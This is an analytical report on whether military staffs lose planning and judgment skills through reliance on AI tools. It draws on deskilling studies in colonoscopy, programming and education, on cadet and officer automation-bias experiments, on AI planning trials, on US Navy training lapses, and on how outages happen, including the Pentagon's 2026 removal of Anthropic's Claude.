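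### Two larger studies found no decline

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, ran a trial in Norway in which thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found at least one polyp of five millimetres or more in 28.3 percent of examinations before AI, 26.7 percent with it and 27.2 percent afterwards. Three of them did worse after AI than before it and three did better, which is what chance would produce.

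This is only partly reassuring. The margin of error allows for a fall from 28 to about 23 percent, almost as large as the Polish one. The Norwegian count also excluded very small polyps, which AI helps with most and which doctors may therefore be most likely to stop looking for. And the software had not measurably helped the experienced doctors while it was on, so they were unlikely to have become dependent on it.

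Pedersen and colleagues suggest another way to reconcile the two results. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Any deskilling might therefore be temporary and disappear some time after people stop using the tool. If so, the Polish figures are the better guide to an outage, which happens while people are still in the habit of using the software, and the Norwegian figures are more relevant to a force that has had months to adjust. This is the only hint about recovery in these studies, and it comes from comparing different doctors in different countries. None of the studies tracked how long people took to get back to normal.

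A Japanese study makes the idea of a temporary effect harder to accept, though. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed one hospital for three years after it installed AI in half of its examination rooms. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), 53 doctors took part. They alternated between rooms with and without AI, much as the Polish doctors alternated between days, so they should have shown the same decline. But in 2,356 examinations without AI, doctors who had started with a detection rate of at least 25 percent kept improving, and the others stayed about where they were.

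This study also has weaknesses. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* welcomes the result but acknowledges that it came from a single centre and that the software's developers were on the research team. The study also had no comparison group that worked without AI throughout. Doctors can improve over three years for reasons unrelated to AI, and gains from experience could have hidden a small loss of skill from relying on it.

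In *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, Henry and East (2026), two doctors based in Britain, pointed out that doctors in the Japanese data found more serious growths when they worked without AI. They found 31 invasive cancers without it and 16 with it, in groups of equal size. Henry and East suggested that the software distracts doctors with trivial growths. In his *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura answered that these cancers averaged about two centimetres across, so the software was unlikely to have affected whether doctors found them, and that the two groups of patients probably differed in some way nobody had measured. He also wrote that studies of deskilling in colonoscopy vary too much in period, population and method to allow definitive conclusions.

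Reviewers are cautious about this evidence. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a September 2026 review, calls the findings on deskilling inconsistent. *Augmentation or erosion*, an October 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, searched more widely across medicine and found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one. A large and lasting loss of skill among experienced doctors now looks unlikely, at least for this kind of tool, but a smaller loss, or one that shows only while people are still using the software, remains quite possible.

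### People who are still learning

A lieutenant who joins in 2026 does not have 28 years of practice to fall back on. The danger for that officer is never acquiring the skill at all, known as never-skilling, and the relevant evidence comes from people who used AI while learning something new.

AI clearly helped the seven less experienced doctors in the Norwegian trial, raising their detection rate from 31.9 to 39.5 percent while they had it. After they lost it, the rate was 36.3 percent, but once the researchers allowed for differences between the doctors, it was about the same as at the start. So using AI had neither improved their unaided skill much nor obviously harmed it. But three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, which is too few to say much about them.

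Another study found that AI might even help trainees. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, compared the later work of six endoscopists, some trained with AI and some without. Across 6,000 patients, those trained with AI had a detection rate 5.3 percentage points higher and spent almost a minute longer on each inspection. This result is evidence against never-skilling only if the endoscopists were working without AI by then, and in a group of six, one or two unusually careful doctors could account for the difference. Still, it is plausible that beginners learn what to look for by using software that repeatedly marks small growths.

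Results from office and classroom tasks are less encouraging. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied 52 programmers learning to use unfamiliar code. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results: AI assistance could weaken the programmers' understanding of concepts and their ability to read and debug code, although some ways of using it preserved learning. Programmers need to read and debug code to check an AI's work, so the tool may have weakened the skills needed to use it safely. A staff officer who has never built a movement plan would have similar trouble finding a mistake in one.

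Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, gave some school students an ordinary chatbot for mathematics practice and others a version designed to give hints instead of answers. Both groups did better during practice, but in a later exam without AI, the students who had used the ordinary chatbot did worse than those who had never had one. The hints version largely avoided this harm. Wu and colleagues cite similar results from experiments on mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension, in which AI improved performance at first but later made people less persistent and worse at working alone.

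Wu and colleagues' own experiment, published in August 2026, shows in more detail how this might happen. They recruited American adults with university degrees and analysed results from 124 of them. Each puzzle gave five clues for putting six objects in the right order. Participants worked alone for about eight minutes, then for 20 minutes with help available to some, then alone again. The "AI" was a button that revealed the correct position of one object, and each use took a small amount off the participant's score. The deduction was smaller for one group than for another, and a third group had no button.

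All three groups improved with practice. The number of objects people placed correctly per minute rose by 1.95 in the group without help, 1.66 in the group with expensive help and 1.32 in the group with cheap help. This order is consistent with easy help impeding learning, but the gap between cheap help and none was not statistically significant. The groups differed more clearly in speed. In the final phase, the cheap-help group was as accurate as the others but took about 112 seconds per puzzle, against 92 seconds in the group that never had help. The expensive-help group was no slower than the group without help, which suggests that access to AI is harmless if people have a reason to use it sparingly.

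The experiment also suggests that a staff's performance with its software on may be a poor guide to how it would perform without it. When the researchers used people's results from the middle phase to predict how they would do alone, the predictions were too high for those who had used the button and too low for those who had not. The errors were modest, around 0.2 objects per minute, but those who had used the button had relied on it for only 20 minutes.

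People who spent a greater share of their time working on a puzzle alone improved more, while the number of times they asked for help made no difference after the researchers accounted for starting ability and independent effort. People chose how long to try alone, so the more motivated ones may have improved more anyway. Still, the result fits the concern that a captain learns little from an AI draft that arrives before the captain has made a first guess. Wu and colleagues also mention research on chess players in which the effect of AI depended on whether it told them what to play or only directed their attention. Maven does both, pointing out vehicles and ranking the weapons to use against them.

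### The essay study that military writers cite

Military authors who warn about AI often cite *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna and colleagues, 2025), an experiment from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In it, 54 adults wrote short essays with a chatbot, with a search engine or with no help while the researchers recorded their brain activity. The more help people had, the less connected the activity in different parts of their brains was. In the first session, 83 percent of the chatbot users could not accurately quote from the essay they had just written.

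These results are little evidence of skill loss. People find it hard to quote sentences they didn't write, and lower brain connectivity during an easier task is not a sign of damage. The experiment came closest to taking the tool away in a final session where people switched conditions, and only 18 of them took part. Other scientists have since published a critique of the analysis and reporting, and Margondai and colleagues treat the study as "suggestive at most". Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026) build a mathematical theory of long-term decline in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, but they say that neither this study nor similar ones establish a persistent decline after people stop using AI. Almost any other source cited here would better support an argument that AI causes lasting harm to judgment.

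### Older evidence from cockpits and laboratories

Aviation faced a version of this problem decades ago, as autopilots took over most of the flying. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner and colleagues (2014) tested airline pilots in a simulator with the automation turned off. According to Margondai and colleagues' summary of this research, the pilots' hand-flying skills remained largely intact, but they had more trouble keeping track of the situation, diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next. Some pilots' minds had also wandered while the automation was flying.

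This result may be the most worrying one for the military, even though it involves no modern AI, because tracking, diagnosing and deciding are much closer to a commander's work than spotting growths on a screen. It also agrees with Bainbridge's expectation that automation would harm mental skills. She expected manual skills to suffer too, but the evidence on that conflicts. In their reply to critics, Budzyń and colleagues cite a later study in which heavy use of automation had diminished pilots' manual skills.

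Studies of skill decay have similar findings. *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur et al., 1998) pooled the results of many earlier experiments and found that people lost more skill the longer they went without practice, and that mental tasks suffered more than physical ones. This suggests that a gunner would remember how to load a howitzer for longer than a staff officer would remember how to plan its fires. However, the people in those experiments had stopped practising completely, while a staff officer who edits AI drafts every day still gets some practice. Nobody has worked out how well such editing substitutes for full practice.

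Onnasch and colleagues (2014), in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, combined experiments on what happens when automation fails. People with more automation generally performed better while it worked and worse when it failed. Failures did the most harm to performance when the automation recommended or chose actions rather than only organising information. By that standard, a headquarters takes little risk by letting software put radar tracks and photographs on one map, and considerably more by letting it write courses of action. But these were mostly laboratory experiments in which the automation failed after a short time, so they show more about how people cope with a sudden failure than about how years of reliance change them.

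There is also evidence that people can hand work to machines without becoming worse at it. Margondai and colleagues point to two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which calculators improved students' mathematical skills. But they also cite a small body of research in which habitual users of satellite navigation had poorer spatial memory, which also declined faster over three years. In the calculator studies, teachers decided when students could use calculators and kept setting problems that required thought. Students using a calculator also still have to decide what to calculate, a decision that a language model can take over.

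### How far the results carry over to command

The colonoscopy findings apply most directly to imagery analysts, who also search video for things that software usually marks. These findings may well understate the risk for other headquarters staff. The endoscopist still steers the camera, inspects the whole bowel and removes the growths, while the AI only adds a mark on the screen. A language model that reads the reports and writes the assessment takes away far more of the user's practice. Even if experienced doctors lose little skill from using the colonoscopy tool, experienced planners could lose more from using a model that does most of their drafting.

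Commanders also rarely make big decisions. A busy endoscopist performs hundreds of examinations a year, yet the Norwegian researchers still planned for about 5,000 examinations to have a good chance of detecting a change of five percentage points. A brigade commander might plan a few major operations in a tour of command. If that commander's judgment became a fifth worse, the ordinary record of exercises and operations would contain far too few cases to show it. Commanders would also have few chances to notice the decline themselves, because they rarely use the skill.

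Military decisions are also harder to score than the tasks in the civilian studies. A laboratory can confirm within days whether a growth was an adenoma, and each logic puzzle had one right answer. A plan to cross a river has no such answer, since it may fail because the enemy was lucky, or succeed even though a better plan would have saved fifty lives. Most of the civilian evidence comes from tasks with clear scores because those are the tasks researchers can study, so it is least informative about the judgments commanders are responsible for, such as whether the enemy is bluffing.

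These experiments all measured individuals or two-person cockpit crews. A military staff could do worse than its members' individual performance would suggest if they have stopped arguing with one another, or better if one experienced major still knows how to plan without software and can tell the rest what to do. The medical and programming studies don't test either possibility. The doctors also didn't face jammed equipment, deception or gunfire when they worked without AI, as a military staff might.

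The largest gap in this research is long-term evidence. The Polish study compared periods of three months, the puzzle experiment took about an hour, and the Japanese study, the longest, lasted three years and involved doctors who were already trained. The tools are too new for anyone to have followed people from learning a profession with AI to becoming its senior members. Medicine will probably have that evidence before the military does. Young endoscopists are already training with AI, and Norway's national registry records how often each doctor finds a polyp, so a decline across a generation should eventually show up in its figures. No army keeps a comparable record of its officers' judgment.

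## What does military experience show?

The evidence closest to a working headquarters comes from tests of AI tools with cadets, staff officers and air crews. Nearly all of these tests measure how people perform while the tool is on. The most useful evidence on what happens to a military skill over ten or twenty years comes from two episodes in the US Navy that did not involve AI.

### Cadets, aircraft and bad advice

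Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave a simple task to 236 cadets at West Point, the academy that trains US Army officers. The cadets had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft on a screen belonged to their own side or the enemy, based on the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. They did five practice rounds with feedback and then ten more, the last five harder. In most of these rounds, a teammate offered an opinion after the cadet answered, and the cadet could keep or change the answer. The researchers described the teammate as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either thoroughly tested or still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random.

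The researchers compared the cadets with 702 civilians aged 25 or under, all with some university education, who had done the same task in an earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where anyone could check the advice against the picture, cadets who were advised by an AI switched to a wrong answer on its advice 3.9 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for civilians. When the researchers counted only the easier rounds where the AI was wrong, and adjusted for age, sex and other differences, the estimates were about 8 percent for cadets and 18 percent for civilians. The cadets also responded sensibly to what they were told about the adviser. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when they heard that it was well tested, and it hardly mattered to them whether it was an AI or a person.

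These future officers showed less automation bias than their civilian peers, though the cadets' figure comes from only 20 mistakes. The reason for the difference is less clear. During practice, the civilians had identified just 52 percent of the aircraft correctly, barely better than chance, compared with 77 percent for the cadets, and people who are guessing lose little by taking advice. The gap in automation bias remained when the researchers allowed for practice scores, but in the same analysis neither those scores nor knowledge of AI predicted who would follow bad advice. This makes it difficult to credit West Point's teaching about AI, and Kahn and colleagues say they can't prove that training made the difference. The civilians also took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become familiar, and fewer than half the cadets invited took part.

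The researchers also measured the opposite error, *algorithm aversion*, which means rejecting an algorithm's advice despite good reason to rely on it. They found it in about 44 percent of rounds for cadets and 45 percent for civilians, and concluded that both groups were much more likely to ignore good advice than to follow bad advice. These figures probably exaggerate the distrust, because they seem to include rounds where the AI agreed with the participant. Each cadet had five easier rounds, and an AI gave advice in about 44 percent of rounds, so there should have been roughly 520 easier rounds with AI advice, close to the 516 the researchers counted. A cadet who was right from the start, learned that the AI agreed and kept the same answer would then count as averse. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own first answer.

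The earlier survey, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), covered 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. People who knew least about AI were slightly averse to it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to rely on it too much, and the tendency levelled off among those who knew most. If officers follow the same pattern, those most likely to over-rely on AI may be the ones with a short course and a few months' practice, which probably describes many of the Pentagon's new users.

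Horowitz and Kahn defended surveying the public by arguing that, for a task like this, there was no reason to expect ordinary people to differ from the personnel who would do it. Their later study with Samotin found a difference. This is a reason to be cautious about applying civilian results to soldiers, including results from studies in which researchers took AI help away from doctors and programmers.

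The cadet study shows that 22-year-olds who can do a task will mostly stick to a correct answer when a machine contradicts them in a quiet survey of about 12 minutes. It did not measure skill loss, and the cadets had not spent years letting the machine answer first.

### Officers who distrust the tools

Studies of serving personnel also find more suspicion of AI than blind faith in it. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), an article in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, describes two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a close replica of a real targeting system. Its abstract, which the security specialist Bruce Schneier reprinted in his blog post *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion, contrary to widespread fears of automation bias. The aversion was stronger when a strike would cause high collateral damage, and it fell when the system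 explained its recommendations.

People may take more care in an experiment than they do weeks into a war. Early press reports from Gaza described Israeli operators approving suggestions from Lavender, a targeting system, within seconds. Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably wrong, so the difference between experiments and war may be smaller than it looks. The Australian Army Research Centre describes simulations of decisions about lethal force which suggest that people may instead ignore an AI tool's data, even when it is in front of them.

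The best evidence on senior officers comes from *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026), which surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. Most were between 36 and 55, and the American military will choose its future generals and admirals from officers like them. Each read nine descriptions of an AI-enabled technology that the Army might use in a large war. The descriptions varied at random in features such as the technology's purpose, precision, how far it acted alone and how many civilians died. The officers rated their trust in the technology, and Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from zero to one.

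Civilian deaths affected trust most, with the highest level lowering it by 0.31 compared with the lowest. Full autonomy lowered trust by 0.09 compared with a system that shared control with a person. The highest precision raised it by 0.11, and international regulation raised it by about the same amount. Trust depended little on whether the technology was in the air, on the ground or in space, or on whether China had it too. One officer wrote that they would "never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is."

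Lushenko presents these results as evidence about strategic-level decisions, but the officers judged technologies such as strike systems and communication relays, and nobody asked them whether they would take an AI's advice on ending a war or deterring an attack. The survey also recorded what they said about trust rather than what they would do when tired and facing a deadline. Lushenko accepts that it could not reproduce that kind of stress or show how attitudes change over time.

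Distrusting software doesn't necessarily prevent dependence on it. A planner can complain about the software every day and still be unable to write the order without it. Distrust can also be a mistake. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing everyone on board. Kahn and colleagues cite this as a case where the ship's combat system had identified the aircraft correctly and the crew overrode it. Commanders need to be able to tell good advice from bad, and a survey of attitudes can't measure that ability.

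### What planning trials measure

Several American trials have used AI in the military planning process. Small Wars Journal's *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (2026) describes one at the Army's Command and General Staff College. A staff of 14 students did mission analysis, the second step of the Army's planning process, in the usual way. Two other students did the same job with AI agents, which were language models each instructed to do a particular part of the staff's work. One agent handled intelligence, another produced estimates and lists of tasks, and a third combined the results.

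The 14 students took about five hours, or roughly 70 hours of human work in total. The pair took two hours, half of it spent setting up the agents, for a total of four. The article rates the AI briefing as 60 percent equivalent to the students' briefing, or 90 percent excluding the slides that needed maps and diagrams, which the agents couldn't draw. It also rates the agents' problem and mission statements as clearer than the students'.

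This was a single trial with one team on each side, and "equivalence" measures how closely the AI's briefing resembled the students', which is not quite the same as its usefulness to a commander. The most interesting result for readiness is that the AI briefing lacked items such as risk assessments, which the article traces to gaps in the agents' instructions. Whoever writes such instructions has to know what a mission analysis should contain, and the students knew this because the Army had taught them to do one by hand.

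Small Wars Journal discusses the worry that junior officers' skills will atrophy, but argues that good use of AI could sharpen them by freeing staff for creative and ethical questions. That may be right, but the trial tested neither possibility. Delaporte (2026), in *Training as the Key Proving Ground for AI Enablement*, quotes a similar claim about a November 2025 wargame at the same college. According to that account, AI sped up the game and led novice planners to apply doctrine more deeply. The account covers only their performance with the AI. If they had applied doctrine equally well on paper a month later, that would be good evidence that AI can teach planning. Delaporte also warns that less experienced users could become dependent on it.

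*AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026), an account from the Army War College, describes a wargame held in July 2025 for officers on a course for the staffs of theatre armies, the headquarters that run the Army's operations across a region. One team asked an AI system called Donovan for a plan as soon as the rules allowed. The plan looked sound but ignored limits on resources. The players noticed the flaw half an hour into the game, but one of them still defended the plan, saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf say the team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

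In another exercise that month, young Army strategists had to recommend a response to a Chinese cyberattack. Neither they nor Donovan mentioned Taiwan, and the lead facilitator had to point out the omission. Wilcox and Metcalf blame the way language models reason, arguing that the models can't infer something absent from the material. But the strategists missed Taiwan too, so the exercise shows at least as clearly that an AI may not catch what a group has overlooked, and that an experienced person in the room might.

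Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal. Teams without AI also cling to the first plan proposed, so showing that Donovan made this worse would require comparing multiple games played with and without it. Donovan was running GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and today's models would probably make fewer elementary errors about resources. Players might then notice the remaining errors less often.

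A brigade of the 101st Airborne Division tried AI under more realistic conditions, during an exercise at the Joint Readiness Training Center in Louisiana. Three captains from its staff reported for the Modern War Institute that the brigade produced three full operations orders in about 23 hours each, considerably faster than most brigades there. In one case, the lead planner talked through the operation at a map for 20 minutes while software transcribed him. Half an hour later, an AI tool had turned the transcript into a correctly formatted draft order.

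The planner, the operations officer and the commander worked out the courses of action at the map without the AI. This is the part of planning that most resembles command, and on Klein's account of how people gain expertise, it is the practice most worth protecting. The section chiefs also caught errors in the AI's drafts, including wrong unit names, invented control measures and travel times off by 30 to 60 minutes. The captains credit training and discipline for catching these errors. They advise other brigades to rehearse planning without the tools, but they don't report testing their own staff that way, and their tools had a good connection throughout.

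### The Air Force's sprints

The trials with the most numerical data are the Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In each two-week sprint, software teams watch military operators at work and build tools to help with one kind of decision. The second sprint, in summer 2025, focused on choosing a weapon for a given target. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) says the tools produced results in under ten seconds, offered 30 times as many options as people working alone and were about as accurate. Major General Robert Claude was more cautious, telling reporters that a human would have to check the results for the foreseeable future because not all of the plans would work (Breaking Defense, 2025).

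The third sprint, in September 2025, moved on to whole courses of action, such as how to get a bomber to its target with the right refuelling and electronic support. American, Canadian and British operators took part. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) reports that people typically needed about 19 minutes and that 48 percent of their options were viable. The software took less than a minute, and 97 percent of the best tool's options were viable.

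That comparison is between the best machine and the typical human. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the work, told Breaking Defense (2026) that it came with plenty of caveats. The simulation also handled weather crudely, with people announcing a closed airfield or a delay by hand. One lieutenant who used the tools described some of their outputs as "about 80% solutions", good enough to build on. Even so, the human figure is one of very few published measurements of how trained operators perform this kind of work unaided, and they failed more often than they succeeded. In an outage, a force would lose some performance that its people never had without the software.

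None of these accounts, from the staff college to the sprints, reports retesting people after the tool was taken away. The organisers wanted to know whether AI helps, so they compared people working with and without it. In the second sprint, crews worked unaided while the developers watched, and the final demonstrations compared humans alone with humans using machines. Testing the operators unaided again a few weeks later would have shown whether they had slipped or improved. Such short exposure would probably have made little difference, but the results would have given the Air Force a baseline.

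The Air Force could still do this. It has human-performance researchers who collect data on the operators, and the sprints were continuing in September 2026 (Edwards, 2026, *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*). In July, *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test* (Host, 2026) reported that a related battle-management experiment had again produced faster decisions. Crews who return to several of these events over the years would be good to test with the software off.

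### When the Navy closed its school for junior officers

Without such tests, the best available guide to slow skill loss in a military is what happened after armed forces stopped teaching a skill. Until 2003, the US Navy sent new surface warfare officers to a months-long classroom course in Newport, Rhode Island. These officers stand watch on the bridge and may later command ships. The Navy closed the course that year, hoping to save money and get officers to sea sooner. It instead gave new officers computer discs to study aboard ship and expected more experienced colleagues to teach them the rest on the job.

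This case is closer to never-skilling than to automation doing people's work for them, because the discs did not steer the ship. Their use rested on the same hope as many plans for AI, that people would learn the fundamentals on the job.

The Navy took years to restore training it had cut. In 2010 a panel led by a retired vice admiral, Phillip Balisle, warned that smaller crews and reduced training were harming the surface fleet. In 2012 the Navy brought back a classroom course, though at about eight weeks it was much shorter than the old one. In 2017 two destroyers collided with merchant ships. Seven sailors died on the *Fitzgerald* off Japan in June, and ten on the *John S. McCain* near Singapore in August. The Navy's investigators called both collisions avoidable. They found that the watch on the *Fitzgerald* had not followed the rules for avoiding other vessels, used the radars properly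 or called the captain when they should have.

The 2003 decision is too simple an explanation for the 2017 collisions. Most junior officers on watch in 2017 had joined after classroom teaching came back, and officers senior enough to command a destroyer had generally joined before it stopped. The officers who had trained on discs were in the middle, running departments and teaching the juniors. That fits the worry that a training gap moves up through the ranks and affects the next generation, but it doesn't show that the gap caused either collision.

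There were also more immediate causes. Ships based in Japan were short of sailors and sailed so often that training slipped. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that more than a third of the warfare certifications held by cruiser and destroyer crews there had expired by June 2017. Many sailors were exhausted. On the *McCain*, touchscreen controls confused the crew, who moved the steering from one console to another without realising it and thought they had lost control of the ship. The National Transportation Safety Board concluded in 2019 that the Navy's poor oversight had led to insufficient training and inadequate bridge procedures. The Navy later decided to put physical throttles back on its destroyers.

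The collisions prompted the Navy to check how well its officers could handle a ship. In early 2018 it used simulators to test 164 junior officers who had already qualified to take charge of a bridge watch. The assessors had no concerns about 27, some concerns about 108 and significant concerns about 29. Many knew the rules but struggled to avoid a collision once one was close. Their ordinary watches would rarely have revealed this, since a good watch keeps the ship out of such situations.

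The results show that a formal qualification can hide weak skills. They can't show how much worse these officers were than earlier ones, because the Navy had no comparable scores from before 2003. The Navy could have run a test like this years earlier, for a small fraction of what the collisions cost.

The Navy took longer to repair its training than to find the weakness. It introduced a four-week ship-handling course for new officers in 2019 and replaced it with a longer one in 2021, 18 years after closing the school. It also added assessments at several points in an officer's career. The Navy still had advantages that an army trying to rebuild its planning skills might lack. Simulators can reproduce a near-collision many times a day, and everyone agrees on what counts as a collision.

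### How the Navy brought back the sextant

In the Navy's other case, satellite navigation did replace a skill. Navigators used to find a ship's position by measuring the height of the sun and stars above the horizon with a sextant and working through tables. Satellite navigation was easier and far more accurate, and the Navy gradually stopped teaching the old method between the late 1990s and 2006. It resumed the training for ships' navigators in 2011 and for Naval Academy students in 2015.

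The Navy made this change because it had become more worried that an enemy could jam satellite signals or attack the computers that used them, and ships needed a backup. No disaster had forced the change. Nothing had required the skill for years, so there was no particular date when anyone discovered its loss. Nobody appears to have published scores showing how far navigators' ability had fallen by 2011, or how far it has recovered since. The Academy's first new lessons took about three hours, enough to understand the method but hardly enough to rely on it in a rough sea with broken cloud.

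This is the more encouraging case, since a military recognised its dependence and acted before it caused harm. But celestial navigation is unusually easy to revive. The method is in textbooks, and a student can check the answer against a satellite fix and see at once how many miles out it is. The US Merchant Marine Academy had also kept teaching it, because civilian ship's officers needed it for their licences, so people who could do it well were still nearby.

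If an army's staffs forgot how to plan a division's attack, the army could find the procedure in its manuals but would have more trouble finding people able to judge a student's plan. Retired officers could help for a while, but no civilian profession practices that skill, and close allies may well have adopted the same software at about the same time.

### The study nobody has done

The missing study would follow real staffs through several years of AI use. It would test them at intervals with the software switched off, along with similar staffs that used it less. It would need to start before the staffs relied on the tools, to record how well they planned without them. The Navy failed to record a similar baseline for ship handling.

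Until the officers who learned to plan without AI retire, researchers can measure what they can do unaided and compare them with lieutenants who have used AI from the start, allowing for the difference in experience. If nobody does this in time, a weak result from a later staff working without AI would be hard to interpret, because there would be no record of how well its predecessors had done on the same problem.

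## What happens when the tool is suddenly unavailable?

An outage is any period in which a staff can't use its tool, whatever the reason. Some outages have happened during wars. Most documented outages involved communications or ordinary computing rather than AI, but they suggest that the damage depends heavily on how much warning people get and how long the tool stays down. Both vary with the cause.

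### Four causes of an outage

Jamming can cut a headquarters off from software that is still running somewhere else. It usually comes without warning, because the enemy chooses when to start. When Russian troops pushed across the border north of Kharkiv in May 2024, Starlink, the satellite internet service that Ukraine's 92nd Assault Brigade relied on, became extremely slow. The *New York Times* reported that soldiers resorted to text messages. Jamming covers a limited area and lasts until the jammer moves or someone destroys it, which could take an hour or several weeks.

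Physical damage to a data centre tends to last longer. Amazon said in March 2026 that drones had damaged its data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during the war with Iran, so an enemy can already hit such buildings. A fire at a government data centre in Daejeon, South Korea, in September 2025 took down more than 600 public systems, many of them for weeks. Hackers can do similar harm to communication links. About an hour before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, hackers disabled tens of thousands of modems on Viasat's satellite network, and many customers had to wait for replacements.

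A software failure also comes without warning, but it can hit every user at once, wherever they are. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. It withdrew the update within 90 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand, and some organisations took days to recover.

Suppliers can withdraw a tool with months of notice or none, and they may never restore it. The United States stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine for about a week in March 2025, and the satellite company Maxar cut Ukrainian users off from images it supplied through an American government programme. That September, Microsoft disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after press reports that the unit was using the company's cloud for mass surveillance of Palestinians.

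The length of an outage probably changes which weakness matters most. In the first hour, the staff mainly need to know where everyone is, and people who have relied on the software to track the battle may not know. After two days, the bigger problem may be that the staff are too few to do the work by hand and haven't slept. Over several months, officers can relearn old methods and commanders can find more staff. This is an inference from Bainbridge's account of operators who have to take over suddenly, because nobody seems to have measured it in a headquarters.

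### How the Pentagon removed Claude

The best-documented case of a military giving up an AI tool is the Pentagon's removal of Claude, the family of language models made by the American company Anthropic. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes the events that led to the removal. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work. The terms of use always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two, partly because it thought Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably.

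On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to comply. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since one treats the product as a danger and the other as essential to the country. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, the day before the air campaign against Iran began, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, but allowed up to six months for those, like the Pentagon, that already depended on it. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. Two days later the Pentagon's chief information officer told its components to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks within 180 days.

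Civilian agencies lost access much more suddenly. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude immediately, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models by the end of the following week. On 2 March, health department officials told employees to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". This advice would have been more useful a year earlier. The Pentagon likewise decided to remove Anthropic before it ordered its contractors to report how much they relied on the company.

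In the meantime, the Pentagon kept using Claude to support operations against Iran despite the blacklisting, according to sources cited in a March Reuters report carried by Air Force Times. Neither side wanted a sudden cutoff. Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as not wanting troops "deprived of important tools in the middle of major combat operations". He had also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier's models.

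Staff who had used Claude to search large datasets sometimes went back to doing this by hand in Microsoft Excel, according to officials and contractors who spoke to Reuters. Programmers lost Claude Code, a tool for writing software. Maven contained prompts and automated sequences of tasks that people had built with Claude Code, so Palantir would have to replace the model and rebuild parts of Maven. Developers also faced losing the AI agents they had made to sift through data. If an organisation spends two years learning how to get good work out of one model, part of that skill may be useless with the next one.

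Within hours of Anthropic's blacklisting, OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on the military's classified networks, according to Scientific American. But Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said on 17 March that it would take more than a month even to start moving off the Anthropic products in use against Iran. A contractor's chief executive told Reuters that certifying a replacement system for military networks could take 12 to 18 months.

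Many users resisted, some by stalling and others by preparing to go back to Claude if the two sides settled. One contractor complained that Grok, xAI's model, often gave inconsistent answers to the same query. People also complain when they lose a product they merely prefer, so these reactions don't show that users were helpless without Claude. The staff who went back to Excel could evidently still do that job without AI. Nobody has published how much longer it took them or what they left undone, which would be much better evidence about readiness than the complaints.

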